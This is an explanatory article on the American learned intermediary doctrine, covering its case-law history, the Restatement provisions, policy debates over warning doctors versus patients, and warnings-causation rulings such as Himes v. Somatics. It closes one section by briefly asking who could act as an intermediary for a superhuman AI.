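# The learned intermediary doctrine: warning experts instead of end users

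## What is the learned intermediary doctrine?

The learned intermediary doctrine is a rule of American product-liability law, which governs when makers and sellers must pay for injuries their products cause. The maker of a prescription drug or medical device must warn the prescribing doctor but need not warn the patient. The doctor is the "learned intermediary" between the company and the patient, an expert who weighs the risk for that particular person. Courts developed the rule between the late 1940s and the 1970s, and every US state now accepts some version of it.

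One of the early cases concerned the antibiotic chloramphenicol, which the drug company Parke-Davis began selling as Chloromycetin in 1949. By 1952 reports had linked it to aplastic anemia, a rare and often fatal condition in which the bone marrow stops making blood cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept the drug on the market with a warning on its labels. Parke-Davis also wrote to 200,000 physicians, telling them not to use the drug indiscriminately for minor infections and to run blood tests on patients who took it. The company had no contact with the patients. In 1958 Dr. John Wolf, who knew of the danger, prescribed the drug to Carney Love for a sore gum and then for bronchitis, and ordered no blood tests. The following spring another doctor found that she had aplastic anemia. She sued both Wolf and the company, and Pierce (1964) set out these facts for the California appeals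 court in *Love v. Wolf*.

A manufacturer must ordinarily warn the end user, the person who uses the product or bears its effects. A person who sues because a manufacturer did not adequately disclose a risk brings a failure-to-warn claim, usually available in either negligence or strict liability. In negligence, the claimant must prove that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned about it. In strict liability, the manufacturer's care is irrelevant. Groban (2024), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, explained that the claimant need only show that the manufacturer did not adequately warn of a risk that was known, or knowable from the best science of the time. Under either theory, the claimant must also prove warnings causation, meaning that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

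Strict liability fits drugs badly because some useful drugs are unsafe however carefully they are made. Even a pure batch of chloramphenicol carried the risk of anemia. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, addressed this problem in its second Restatement of Torts. A Restatement is an organized summary of judge-made law that binds nobody until a court adopts it, though courts often do. Hall (2004), in *Reimagining the Learned Intermediary Rule for the New Pharmaceutical Marketplace*, quotes the key comment, under which an "unavoidably unsafe" product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and supplies a proper warning. A drug case can therefore depend heavily on the warning and on who was supposed to receive it.

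Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug's manufacturer must warn the doctor instead of the patient. Parke-Davis would therefore satisfy its duty to the patient, Love, by adequately warning the doctor, Wolf. The manufacturer must still tell doctors about every more-than-negligible risk that the medical community does not already know, although Groban notes that it may leave out merely speculative risks. Once warned, the doctor is responsible for informing the patient.

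### How courts arrived at the rule

Histories of the doctrine tend to begin with a 1948 ruling by New York's Supreme Court, which is a trial court. A thirteen-month-old child had died after a doctor prescribed two child-size suppositories a day, when the proper dose, according to the complaint, was half of one. The complaint also alleged that the manufacturer's advertisements in medical journals left out the dosage or did not state it clearly enough. Steuer (1948), in *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, dismissed the claim against the company. He conceded that the same allegations would be sufficient if the public could buy the drug without a prescription. But he saw no reason to think that a physician would substitute a drug company's judgment for his own, or rely on the company's information without knowing what it was.

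*Marcus* is a weak basis for what came later. *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (Arnold and Duncan, 2014), a short history by two lawyers at a firm that defends drug companies, describes it as a ruling that the maker did not have to warn the child's parents. But the complaint was about what the company told doctors, and Steuer ruled for the company even on that, which is more than the modern rule would allow, though he gave the plaintiff leave to amend. In *Gielskie v. State* (1959), the New York Court of Claims cited a later ruling in the same litigation for a maker's duty to advise on safe use, and added that a maker could not escape liability to patients by selling only to doctors. The part of Steuer's opinion that lasted is the contrast between a prescription drug and one that anybody can buy off the shelf.

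Love's case produced a clearer statement. Pierce reasoned that because only a doctor could supply or prescribe the drug, any duty to warn had to be a duty to warn the doctor, "the only effective means by which warning could help the patient." A company that had adequately warned doctors had no further duty to make sure the warning reached the patient. But Parke-Davis did not get its case dismissed, because its advertisements and sales representatives had played down the danger, and Pierce held that a jury could find that this promotion had cancelled the warnings. He reversed Love's $334,046 judgment because of her lawyer's outrageous conduct at the trial. According to the opinion in a later appeal of *Love v. Wolf*, the retrial ended with $180,000 against the company and a verdict in the doctor's favour, after which the trial judge ordered another trial on the doctor's liability and the sum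 the company owed.

The doctrine's name comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), which courts usually cite as a 1966 decision. Maxine Cornish had taken chloroquine, which doctors used to treat arthritis, daily for about four years, and it had permanently damaged her sight. The first medical article on the condition appeared in October 1959, when she had been on the drug for almost a year. Sterling added the risk to a product card in 1960, but the jury heard evidence that doctors did not regularly consult those cards. The company did not write to all doctors until January 1963, after Cornish had stopped taking the drug.

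Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that strikes only a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted that argument for over-the-counter goods, partly because a label is little use to a buyer who does not know about her own allergy. The Eighth Circuit replied that a prescription drug is different because the buyer's doctor is "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer." A doctor who knows the symptoms has an excellent chance of preventing the injury, especially if it develops slowly. The judges therefore coined the phrase to hold a company liable, since a warning was worth giving when a doctor could act on it. They also refused to let Sterling blame Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. If the company had not made reasonable efforts to warn those doctors, it was liable whatever they did or failed to do.

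Later courts borrowed Judge Wisdom's wording in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*. Wisdom (1974) wrote that a prescription drug's maker need only warn the prescribing physician of its dangers. Such drugs are complex and vary in their effects, and the doctor can consider both the drug's properties and the patient's susceptibilities. The doctor's choice is "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative." Alabama's Supreme Court quoted from this passage when it adopted the doctrine ten years later. Wyeth nevertheless lost the case, as did the drug company in the case that produced the other classic statement of the doctrine. A nurse at a county clinic in Texas had given Wyeth's oral polio vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes with no doctor present, and the jury found that the vaccine had given her polio. Because nobody had made an individual medical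 judgment, Wisdom held that Wyeth should have warned her parents or made sure that the health department did.

### The Restatement's version and the doctrine's reach

In May 1997 the American Law Institute approved a new Restatement for product liability, as Henderson, Patterson and colleagues (1997), in *Restatement Third, Torts*, report; Henderson was one of the scholars who drafted it. The doctrine is in section 6(d). Under that section, a drug or device that patients can get only on prescription is "not reasonably safe" if the maker does not give reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks to:

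1. the prescriber and any other health-care professionals who could use them to make an injury less likely; or
2. the patient, if the maker knows or has reason to know that no such professional will be able to do that.

Both limbs depend on whether a professional is in a position to make use of a warning. The words "has reason to know" also matter. Wyeth said it did not know how the Texas clinic would give out its vaccine, but its own witness testified that the whole industry knew most people got the vaccine in mass programmes or county clinics. On those facts, Anita Reyes would fall under the patient limb.

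Owens (2022) wrote in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly*, a Washington Supreme Court decision in a suit over the drug Cialis and the risk of stroke, that every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico had adopted the doctrine "in some iteration." The law firm Reed Smith quotes that line in a state-by-state survey, which its lawyers wrote to help other defence lawyers argue for the doctrine. The survey is useful for finding cases, but Reed Smith's lawyers say openly that they want the rule to spread. The doctrine now covers much more than drugs. The survey lists decisions that apply it to vaccines and to medical devices, from hip implants to the electroconvulsive machine in *Himes*. Courts in Alabama and Arkansas, among others, have extended it to pharmacists, who generally need not warn customers about a drug that a doctor has validly prescribed.

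The doctrine varies a fair amount by state. Colorado's version comes from its intermediate appeals court, and the survey found no Alaska precedent on devices, vaccines or pharmacists. An Arizona appeals court declined in 1994 to protect a pharmacy under the doctrine. West Virginia's highest court rejected the doctrine outright in 2007, but the legislature adopted it by statute in 2016.

Canada's Supreme Court accepted the doctrine in *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), a case about a ruptured breast implant. The majority held that a maker fulfills its duty to the patient only if the intermediary knows nearly as much as the maker does. Dow Corning lost because it had not told surgeons enough of what it knew about ruptures.

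European law has no separate rule of this kind. Under the European Union's 1985 directive on defective products and Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a court asks whether the product is as safe as people have a right to expect in all the circumstances. Those circumstances can include what the maker told doctors, as the English High Court accepted in *Wilkes v. DePuy* (2016), a case about a fractured artificial hip. A new EU directive keeps the expectation test for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. European patients also get information directly, because makers of medicines must normally include a patient leaflet in the package.

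### What the doctrine leaves in place

According to Groban, the doctrine defines what a drug maker's duty to warn consists of; it is neither a defence nor an immunity from the maker's general duty of care to patients. A company that gives doctors a poor warning, or none, has breached its duty to the patient, who can sue in negligence or strict liability. Hall's complaint that American law has in effect immunised the drug industry therefore goes too far as a description of the rule itself. In *Watts v. Medicis Pharmaceutical Corporation* (2016), for example, the Arizona Supreme Court adopted section 6(d) and, in the same judgment, revived the lawsuit of Amanda Watts, who had developed lupus after taking an acne drug.

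Hall is more convincing about how courts apply the rule. He argues that when the product is a prescription drug, courts presume almost irrebuttably that a doctor is the right person to warn, and hardly consider whether the particular patient had an effective doctor. For other products that reach users through a knowledgeable buyer, courts examine the facts before they let the supplier rely on that buyer. For a patient whose doctor is hurried or absent, a limited duty to warn may differ little from an immunity.

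If the company properly warned the doctor and the doctor didn't pass the warning on, the patient's claim is against the doctor, not the company. The claim may fall under the law of informed consent, which requires doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would weigh in deciding whether to take the drug. If the doctor prescribed the drug carelessly, as Love said Wolf had, the claim is for malpractice. Doctor and company can both be liable for the same injury if a bad warning and bad medical practice each helped cause it.

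The doctrine presupposes someone who can understand the maker's warning and also knows the patient. It is much less obvious who that would be if the product were a superhuman system, an AI that outperforms every human expert in the relevant domain. The system's principal, the person or body it acts for, would be in a position somewhat like Carney Love's, dependent on something she could not evaluate herself. Could a human expert or another AI stand between the system and its principal and do what the law expects of the doctor?

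## Why might warning the doctor protect the patient better?

Judges usually defend the doctrine as a protection for patients. The law professor Lars Noah collected four of their reasons in a 1997 article on drug advertising. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey quoted his list in full, then found that most of the reasons did not hold for drugs that companies advertise to the public. Reed Smith's collection of rulings, which runs to 2025, quotes part of that passage from *Perez* to support the doctrine. Each reason depends on a factual assumption, and some of these assumptions hold less well than they once did.

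Courts are reluctant to come between doctor and patient. If a company's leaflet contradicts the doctor, the argument goes, the patient will trust the doctor less. This assumes that the doctor and patient have a relationship worth protecting, and that the patient does better to follow the doctor when the company disagrees. Reed Smith's best example is off-label prescribing, in which a doctor uses a drug for a purpose that the FDA has not approved. The FDA limits what companies may say about such uses, so the patient would get a leaflet written for people with a different illness. A 2006 study that Reed Smith cites put off-label use at 21% of prescriptions by office-based doctors, but found strong scientific support for only 27% of those off-label prescriptions. Reed Smith reports the second figure without discussing it. Some of the patients whose prescriptions lacked strong support might have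 benefited from a reason to ask questions. Carney Love might have too, because Wolf ordered none of the blood tests that Parke-Davis advised, and a leaflet telling her to expect them would have given her a good reason to trust him less.

A doctor may also be better placed than a company to explain the risks, and has to explain them anyway to get the patient's informed consent. Owens emphasized this in *Dearinger*. Companies do not know their customers' medical histories, so they can only issue broad warnings, which a doctor then simplifies and tailors to the patient. This assumes that the doctor has absorbed the company's warning, knows the patient and has time to talk. The Supreme Court of New Jersey doubted that doctors still had the time, and cited a 1997 FDA survey in which only a third of 1,000 patients had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects.

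Noah also lists the companies' lack of any good way to reach patients. Pharmacists usually counted pills out of bulk containers, so a leaflet packed at the factory would have got no further than the pharmacy. This is now the weakest of the four reasons. Starcher (2007), concurring in West Virginia's rejection of the doctrine in *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl*, lists ways to reach patients: labels on bottles, pamphlets in boxes, warnings on free samples and the printed sheets that pharmacists already hand out. Hall thinks the difficulty varies with the drug, since a company has fewer ways to reach somebody about to have a surgical anaesthetic than somebody collecting antibiotic tablets. Girod (2007), in *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine: An Efficient Protection for Patients, Past and Present*, a defence of the rule in the *Indiana Law Review*, replies that a company can reach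 consumers well enough to sell to them and still be unable to give a particular patient a warning that fits her. That seems right, but it is a point about the doctor's knowledge of the patient, and it would hold even if companies could reach every patient.

Finally, the information is complex, and courts assume both that patients could not follow it and that nobody could write a version they could follow. Hall concedes that most patients cannot understand what companies send to doctors, but he points out that Americans spent $11.2 billion in 1990 on over-the-counter drugs with only the maker's warnings to guide them. Some of those drugs were complex, and none were free of risk. Complexity is a good reason not to give patients the doctor's label, but a much weaker reason to give them no warning at all.

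### Who can prevent the injury most cheaply?

Girod relies less on Noah's list than on a general view of what liability is for. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injury, is partly meant to keep down the cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them. A duty should therefore fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Girod takes this framework from Richard Ausness, a law professor who firmly supports the doctrine.

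A drug company knows the most about its drug because it ran the trials and receives the reports of injuries. To turn that knowledge into advice for one patient, it would have to take her history, examine her and keep track of her other prescriptions. Her doctor has to do most of this anyway, so on this argument it is easier for the company to inform the doctor about the drug than to learn about the patient itself.

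How much the doctor's knowledge is worth depends on how unevenly the risk is spread. Take an invented drug that causes a serious injury in 1 in 1,000 patients. It leaves the body through the kidneys, and a second, common drug slows it down further. Suppose that 100,000 people take it and nobody screens them first:

| Patient's situation | Patients | Injuries | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys, no second drug | 88,000 | 20 | 1 in 4,400 |
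| Healthy kidneys, second drug | 5,000 | 10 | 1 in 500 |
| Poor kidneys, no second drug | 6,000 | 20 | 1 in 300 |
| Poor kidneys, second drug | 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 20 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is the average risk for the whole population, but no group within it has that risk. Suppose the drug also prevents an equally serious injury in 1 in 200 of the people who take it, whichever group they are in. Judged by the average risk, it prevents five injuries for each one it causes, so anybody should take it. But for a patient with poor kidneys who also takes the second drug, it causes ten injuries for each one it prevents. A doctor with such a patient's recent blood test and list of medicines can see that she should not take it.

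If a company printed the whole table in a leaflet, a patient might not be able to find her own row, because she may not know how well her kidneys work or which of her pills is the dangerous one. The table would also be very long, since ten yes-or-no facts about a patient make 1,024 combinations. Nor could the company easily fill it in. Girod quotes the observation that a company can hardly test a new drug with every other medicine that might interact with it. The doctor doesn't have this data either and has to make an educated guess for most combinations, but can base it on facts about the patient that the company does not have.

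The *Karl* litigation shows what can happen if the doctor misses the danger. In May 1999 Nancy Gellner's doctor prescribed her Propulsid, and she died on the third day after she started taking it. The maker, Janssen, contended that her other illnesses and medicines should have ruled the drug out and that it had warned her doctor adequately, while the doctor blamed Janssen's warnings. No court had settled the facts when the case reached West Virginia's highest court. If Janssen was right, Gellner was in the same position as the patients in the table's fourth row, and her doctor missed a danger he was responsible for noticing.

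Ausness also argues that the doctrine lowers the cost of lawsuits. If the duty is always to warn the doctor, a company knows in advance what it must do, and a judge can often dismiss a weak claim before trial. If courts had to ask how well each doctor had performed, more cases would go to juries. Girod accepts that such an inquiry might compensate victims better, and she writes in a footnote that compensation is perhaps the most important aim of tort law. So by her own account, the argument from cheap prevention leaves out compensation, which matters a great deal to a patient whose doctor has failed her. It matters especially if the doctor is beyond the reach of American courts or has no money to pay, as Hall says of some doctors who prescribe online.

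### Can a warning do harm?

One reason for the rule is that a warning might lead a patient to refuse a drug and die. A California appeals court made this argument in *Carmichael v. Reitz* (1971), taking it from a 1964 article by Paul Rheingold. A patient who got the full technical information would have no way to evaluate it, the argument went, and "might actually object to the use of the drug, thereby jeopardizing his life." Kentucky's Supreme Court made the same argument in *Larkin v. Pfizer* (2004). It worried that companies list scores of side effects, however unlikely, and that a lay reader might overreact and give up a vital treatment.

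The facts of *Carmichael* are a rather poor example of this. In May 1964 James Reitz, a gynaecologist, prescribed the hormone pill Enovid to Vira Carmichael for endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the pelvis. She had painful periods and wanted to become pregnant. Reitz testified that he told her about nausea, vomiting and bleeding. He knew of a statistical link between Enovid and blood clots but did not believe that the drug caused them. Eleven days after her first pill she was coughing up blood, and surgeons soon operated on a large vein to stop more clots from reaching her lungs. Experts disagreed about whether Enovid had caused the clots, and the jury found for its maker, Searle. But Reitz admitted that she had no overwhelming need for the drug. If a full warning had led her to refuse it, her painful periods would have continued, but refusing would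 not have endangered her life.

She also knew of earlier symptoms that her doctor did not know about. Searle's literature from March 1964 advised against Enovid for patients who had previously had clots in the lungs, unless the doctor had an overwhelming reason to prescribe it. Carmichael had had sudden chest pain and fever in 1961 and again in 1963, when she also coughed up blood. Her doctors at the time called it flu. Reitz's clinic took the fuller history only after her operation, and he then reported to the FDA that these episodes might have been minor clots. A plain question about coughing up blood in a patient leaflet might have brought this out sooner. A doctor's knowledge of the patient depends partly on what the patient thinks is worth mentioning, and a warning can help her decide what to mention.

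It is also not clear that she would have refused. The California Court of Appeal found no substantial evidence that a fuller explanation would have deterred her. In 1967 she took Enovid again, under another doctor, in a test partly meant to help her lawsuit. When signs of clotting returned, the doctor let her choose whether to continue, and she took the next pill, though she said she was more afraid than before. This was hardly an ordinary medical decision, but it fits poorly with courts' use of the case to show the danger of frightening patients.

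The argument is more plausible for a drug that the patient needs to survive, and one badly chosen case does not refute it. Suppose a frightening leaflet for the invented drug leads 5% of the 88,000 lowest-risk patients to refuse it. Those 4,400 people avoid one injury from the drug and suffer 22 that it would have prevented. Suppose the leaflet also leads half of the 1,000 highest-risk patients to refuse. They avoid 25 injuries from the drug and suffer two or three that it would have prevented. The gains and losses roughly cancel. If doctors had already kept the drug from the highest-risk group, the leaflet would do only harm, because the remaining patients are better off on average taking the drug. The fear of over-warning therefore makes most sense where doctors screen patients well. Acting on it where they screen poorly would keep patients ignorant of a danger that nobody else is watching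 for.

Evidence suggests that direct warnings can alarm patients too much or too little. Noah (2019), in *Giving Personal Injury Attorneys Who Run Misleading Drug Ads a Dose of ...*, argues that lawyers' advertisements about dangerous drugs may put patients' health at risk. These advertisements reach patients without going through a doctor, but a lawyer looking for clients has reasons to alarm people that someone writing a balanced leaflet does not. The Supreme Court of New Jersey quoted research finding that consumers often took general warnings in drug advertisements, such as advice to see a doctor, as reassurance that their condition was treatable. The wording of a warning probably matters more than Rheingold allowed.

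### Why not warn both?

The proposal under debate is for companies to warn both doctors and patients. Hardly anybody wants them to warn only patients; Noah noted in 1997 that even the rule's critics did not propose it. Starcher would make an exception for patients who cannot read a warning, such as those in surgery or an emergency room, but thinks that companies can usually reach everyone else. Girod answers that more liability would not enable companies to warn individuals effectively. This shows that a leaflet cannot replace the doctor, but Starcher does not claim that it can, and a leaflet could still add something. A patient in the table's highest-risk group could learn from one sentence that kidney disease and the second drug are a dangerous combination, and ask about it.

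Printing that sentence costs little, but defenders of the rule worry that the leaflet will scare patients away from treatment and lead to lawsuits over whether it was good enough. The doctrine allows companies to print leaflets voluntarily and regulators to require them, so the argument is mostly about whether an injured patient can sue the company over a leaflet that was bad or missing.

That possibility matters because it affects how carefully companies write. Starcher argues that the doctrine discourages clear warnings to both patients and doctors, since a company can send doctors long warnings and leave them to find what matters. His complaint about patients is sound, because a company that cannot be liable for an unclear leaflet has less reason to write a clear one. He is less convincing about doctors, because a company that warns them badly is still liable. Liability may also make warnings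 longer, because a company is safer if it lists everything. In that case, a new duty to patients might produce the long lists that worried Kentucky's judges, unless courts penalised companies for unreadable leaflets.

Hall is concerned with a different incentive. A company that keeps its protection whether or not the patient had an effective doctor has little reason to care how its drug reaches people. He would give the company a defence only if it had reason to think that the intermediary could reduce the risk, which would give it a reason to avoid online pharmacies that prescribe from a checklist. Ausness, in a passage that Girod quotes, answers the related complaint that companies do not deserve the rule's protection. He writes that if the rule mainly benefits consumers, the companies' conduct should not necessarily decide whether courts keep it. His argument is fair, but it assumes that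 consumers do benefit, which Hall disputes.

Critics also call the doctrine paternalistic. Starcher reads it as presuming that patients are too simple-minded to understand a warning, and Hall thinks it belongs to a time when patients left nearly everything to the doctor. Girod replies that the rule rests on the doctor's expertise, which helps the patient make her own choice. In Girod's view, doctors know more about medicine than their patients do, but both have equal moral authority. She adds that the old family doctor had largely disappeared before courts named the doctrine. About 70% of American doctors were in family practice in 1940, but only about 20% were general practitioners after the war.

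Her reply defends the claim that doctors can fit a warning to a patient, but not the argument based on fear of over-warning. Girod borrows a definition of paternalism as refusing to go along with a person's wishes or choices for their own benefit. Keeping a risk from a patient because she might decide against the drug comes very close to that. Girod also cites *Terhune v. A.H. Robins* (1978) for the view that patients look to their doctors for guidance, but in the same opinion Washington's Supreme Court wrote that the physician decides which facts to tell the patient. Defenders of the doctrine could better avoid the charge of paternalism by dropping Rheingold's argument and relying on the doctor's knowledge.

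### Gatekeeper, translator and selector

The question is difficult partly because the doctor does three jobs at once, and a reason to give the doctor one of them is not always a reason to give the doctor the others.

A doctor who recognises a dangerous combination of drugs can refuse to prescribe it. The patient cannot lawfully get the drug without a prescription, so the refusal protects her even if she never learns the reason. The doctor needs only the legal power to refuse and enough knowledge to use it. A leaflet cannot withhold a drug, and buyers of over-the-counter drugs have nobody to make this decision for them.

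As a translator, the doctor puts technical information into terms the patient can understand. A pharmacist or a company employee who writes well can also do much of this. The complexity of drug information is a reason to have a translator, but that does not mean the translator should decide what the patient hears.

As selector, the doctor picks out which of the many listed risks are material to this patient. To do this, he must know about her body, such as the state of her kidneys, and what she cares about. Girod gives the example of two men with the same prostate cancer. One accepts a higher chance of impotence for a better chance of a cure, while the other prefers a treatment that is less likely to work but carries a lower risk of impotence. A doctor who knew only their test results could not tell which risk mattered more to each man. Reitz was acting as selector when he told Carmichael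 about nausea and treated the link with clots as a coincidence. He could have explained clots to her in a minute, and he had the power to withhold the pill, but neither helped her once he had decided that the risk was not real.

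## Whose decision counts, the doctor's or the patient's?

A patient who sues over a poor warning has to prove warnings causation, meaning that a better warning would have prevented her injury. Because the company's warning goes to her doctor, her proof depends on what he would have done with a better one. If he testifies that he would have prescribed the product even with a stronger warning, many courts dismiss her claim. In June 2024 the California Supreme Court held in *Himes v. Somatics* that she can still win if he would have told her about the risk and a prudent patient would then have refused the product.

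### The *Himes* decision

Somatics makes a machine for electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), a decades-old treatment for severe depression in which a doctor sends a short electric current through a patient's head to set off a seizure. Michelle Himes had taken at least nine antidepressants and antipsychotics but got worse, and she had been hospitalized several times for severe depression or suicidal thoughts. Dr. Raymond Fidaleo then gave her ECT 26 times. She alleges that she heard only about short-term memory loss, and that Somatics never told Fidaleo its machine could cause permanent brain damage and severe, permanent amnesia.

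Somatics asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. For that purpose it assumed that ECT had caused Himes's injuries and that it had failed to warn Fidaleo about them, but it argued that Fidaleo's testimony showed he would have recommended ECT anyway. The federal trial judge agreed and ruled for Somatics. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, found that no reasonable juror could think a stronger warning would have changed Fidaleo's decision, but that a juror could find he would have learned of the warning and passed it on to Himes. The case therefore depended on a point of California law, which the Ninth Circuit sent to the state's highest court as a "certified question". It asked whether a patient must show that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision to prescribe, or whether it is enough that the doctor would have passed the warning on and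 that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have declined.

Somatics argued that only the doctor's decision to prescribe mattered, because patients rely on their doctors' expertise. It also repeated the worry from *Carmichael* that patients might refuse vital treatment, this time as an argument about causation. Groban, writing for a unanimous court, answered that California's informed consent law leaves the decision to the patient once she knows the risks. If her decision made no difference, the law would have no reason to require her consent. He also quoted the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *McNeil v. Wyeth* (2006) that a bad label "effectively sabotages the function of the intermediary" if it leads a doctor not to tell his patient about a risk that would have made her refuse.

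The court therefore chose the second option. The intermediary informs the patient's choice but does not replace it. A doctor can still prevent the treatment by refusing to prescribe it, but if he is willing to prescribe it, the patient must also agree.

Himes also argued that once Somatics had failed to warn Fidaleo, it owed the warning to her directly, and she did not have to prove causation through him. Groban rejected this argument because a company that fails to warn the doctor does not then acquire a duty to warn the patient. He also kept the doctor's advice in the test. The imaginary patient hears the warning from a doctor who explains it, tries to calm her fears and still recommends the treatment. The claimant must show that a prudent person would have declined the treatment despite that advice.

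Himes also argued that her own testimony should be enough. Groban required an objective test, which California already used in suits against doctors over informed consent. By the time of trial, the patient has been injured and may sincerely believe that she would have refused the treatment when she would not have. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), which Groban quotes, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., called such testimony a speculative answer to a hypothetical question. An objective test also works when the patient has died or cannot testify.

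Groban told courts to picture the prudent person in the patient's own situation, not as an average patient. They should consider how ill the patient was, whether the treatment was new or established, what else she had tried, how much the treatment was likely to help, and anything else particular to her. In one of his examples, a man left largely paralysed by earlier surgery depended on his arms and shoulders to move at all. A doctor manipulated his shoulder under anaesthetic, and he suffered a torn rotator cuff and a broken bone. A jury could find that a prudent person in his position would have refused if he had known the risk, especially as physical therapy had already brought some improvement.

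Under this test, a patient who really would have refused loses if a jury finds her reasons imprudent. The court was also stricter about the patient's hindsight than about the doctor's. The courts took Fidaleo's word about what he would have done, but Himes's word about her own decision could not be enough. A doctor is also guessing about the past, and he may want to defend his judgment or shift blame to the company.

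### Courts that ask only about the doctor

Somatics told the California court that "a vast body" of decisions elsewhere supported it, but Groban found much less agreement. The highest courts of Mississippi, New Jersey and Ohio had suggested that the doctor's decision was what mattered, but none had considered an argument like Himes's. Decisions in Texas and Utah seemed to leave room for the patient's choice. The few courts that had rejected the argument outright mostly gave no reasons, or repeated that doctors are best placed to weigh risks. As Groban pointed out, this last point explains why the company should warn the doctor, but not why courts should ignore the patient's refusal.

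The next year, another federal appeals court heard a case about the same machine under Nebraska law, *Thelen v. Somatics, LLC* (Marcus, 2025). Jeffrey Thelen had 95 ECT treatments at an Omaha hospital between 2014 and 2016. He later suffered severe memory loss, and his mother testified that he could not remember many of his relatives. The jury found that Somatics had not adequately warned his doctor, but that this failure had not caused his injury.

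The trial judge had told the jury that Thelen must prove his doctor "would have altered his conduct" if Somatics had given a proper warning. A doctor who passes on a new warning has arguably altered his conduct. But Somatics's lawyer told the jury that Thelen had to prove the doctor would have withheld ECT, and Marcus thought this was a reasonable reading of the instruction. Nebraska's courts had not settled the point, so he relied on federal trial judges who had read the state's law the same way.

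Thelen might well have lost in California too. Before each treatment he signed a form that listed permanent memory loss among the risks, and he complained that nobody had used the words "brain damage". Two of his own experts treated permanent memory loss and brain damage as much the same thing. A jury applying Groban's test could easily have decided that somebody who had accepted the risk of permanent memory loss 95 times would not have refused treatment if warned of brain damage.

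The Ninth Circuit's *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2026), which ended the Washington lawsuit over Cialis and strokes, is a clearer example of the narrow approach. David Dearinger's urologist, Dr. Bardin, had prescribed 20 mg pills in 2007 and later changed to a daily 5 mg dose. In 2017 another doctor, Horst, refilled the 5 mg prescription, but Dearinger soon stopped taking them. He had his stroke in January 2018, after taking one of the old 20 mg pills. Bardin testified that a different label would not have changed his decision. Horst testified that with a stronger warning he would not have given Cialis to anyone with Dearinger's family history of such strokes.

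The judges held that only Bardin's testimony counted, since he had prescribed the pill. They predicted that Washington's highest court would not extend a company's duty to doctors who treat a patient without prescribing the drug. They did not discuss whether Bardin would have passed a stronger warning on, or whether a prudent patient would then have refused. The ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP defends the result in *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026) on the ground that the prescriber is best placed to weigh the risks for the patient. That supports sending the warning to the prescriber, but it is a poor reason to ignore another doctor who might have told Dearinger to throw the old pills away.

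### How courts have used *Himes*

When Himes's own case returned to the federal trial court in October 2024, the judge let it go to a jury. Fidaleo had said he would "have to see" evidence that ECT could stop a patient from forming new memories, but that he would tell patients about the risk and include any such warning from Somatics in his consent form. On the patient's choice, the judge pointed to treatments Himes had not tried, such as individual therapy, and to evidence disputing ECT's long-term safety.

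Defence lawyers dislike this ruling. According to the Drug and Device Law Blog's *California District Court Punts on Learned Intermediary Causation Post Himes* (2024), nobody had offered Himes individual therapy or would have shown her the disputed evidence, so a person in her position could not have refused on those grounds. The point about the evidence is fair, because Groban's test depends on what the doctor would have told her. The point about therapy is weaker. Groban lists the availability of other treatments as a factor, and a treatment can be available to a patient before anybody has offered it. He also expects doctors to describe alternatives when they recommend a treatment.

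*From Pharma to Produce*, a March presentation by two defence lawyers at Reed Smith (Boranian and Johansen, 2026), lists five trial-court rulings as fallout from *Himes*. The defendant company won only one outright. In *Robi v. Merck*, a California judge refused to dismiss a claim because Merck had offered no evidence that the doctors would not have passed on a stronger warning. Only one of the five rulings applied another state's law.

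That one was a Pennsylvania case about the BioZorb, a small implant that marks where a surgeon has removed a breast tumour so that radiation can be aimed there. Joye Rishell received one in May 2022. By August it had broken through her skin, and she needed surgery to remove it. Her surgeon, Dr. John Turner, testified that he would have told her about this risk if he had known of it, and that knowing "could have" led him not to use the device. Burroughs ruled in January 2025 that a jury should decide (*In re BioZorb Device Products Liability Litigation*). Citing *Himes*, she noted that a reasonable patient might have refused the implant even if Turner had recommended it.

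Hudson (2025) objects that Burroughs cited no Pennsylvania authority for this, and argues that other states should not follow *Himes* because it invites speculation and will damage the relationship between doctor and patient. The complaint about authority is reasonable, but the citation mattered less than he implies because Burroughs also had a conventional ground. Turner's testimony would have let a jury find that he would not have implanted the device. Gibson, the patient in another BioZorb case, had no such evidence. Her surgeon stood by the decision to use the device, and Winston & Strawn's *BioZorb and the Power of Causation* reports that the warning claim failed because nothing showed what the surgeon would have done knowing the risks.

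### Presuming that the doctor would have listened

Some courts make this easier for patients with a "heeding presumption". Once a patient shows that a warning was inadequate, the court presumes that the doctor would have heeded an adequate one, and the company must produce evidence that he would not have. According to JD Supra's *50 State Heeding Presumption Survey*, sixteen jurisdictions among the states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia expressly recognise some form of the presumption. California does not, and a Connecticut statute puts the burden of proof on the claimant.

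The presumption originally protected sellers. A comment in the second Restatement allowed a seller who had given a warning to assume that people would read and heed it. Courts then turned the idea against sellers by presuming that people would also have heeded a warning the seller never gave. Bexis (2014), a defence-side blogger who surveyed the states, notes that the drafters of the third Restatement called the original wording "unfortunate".

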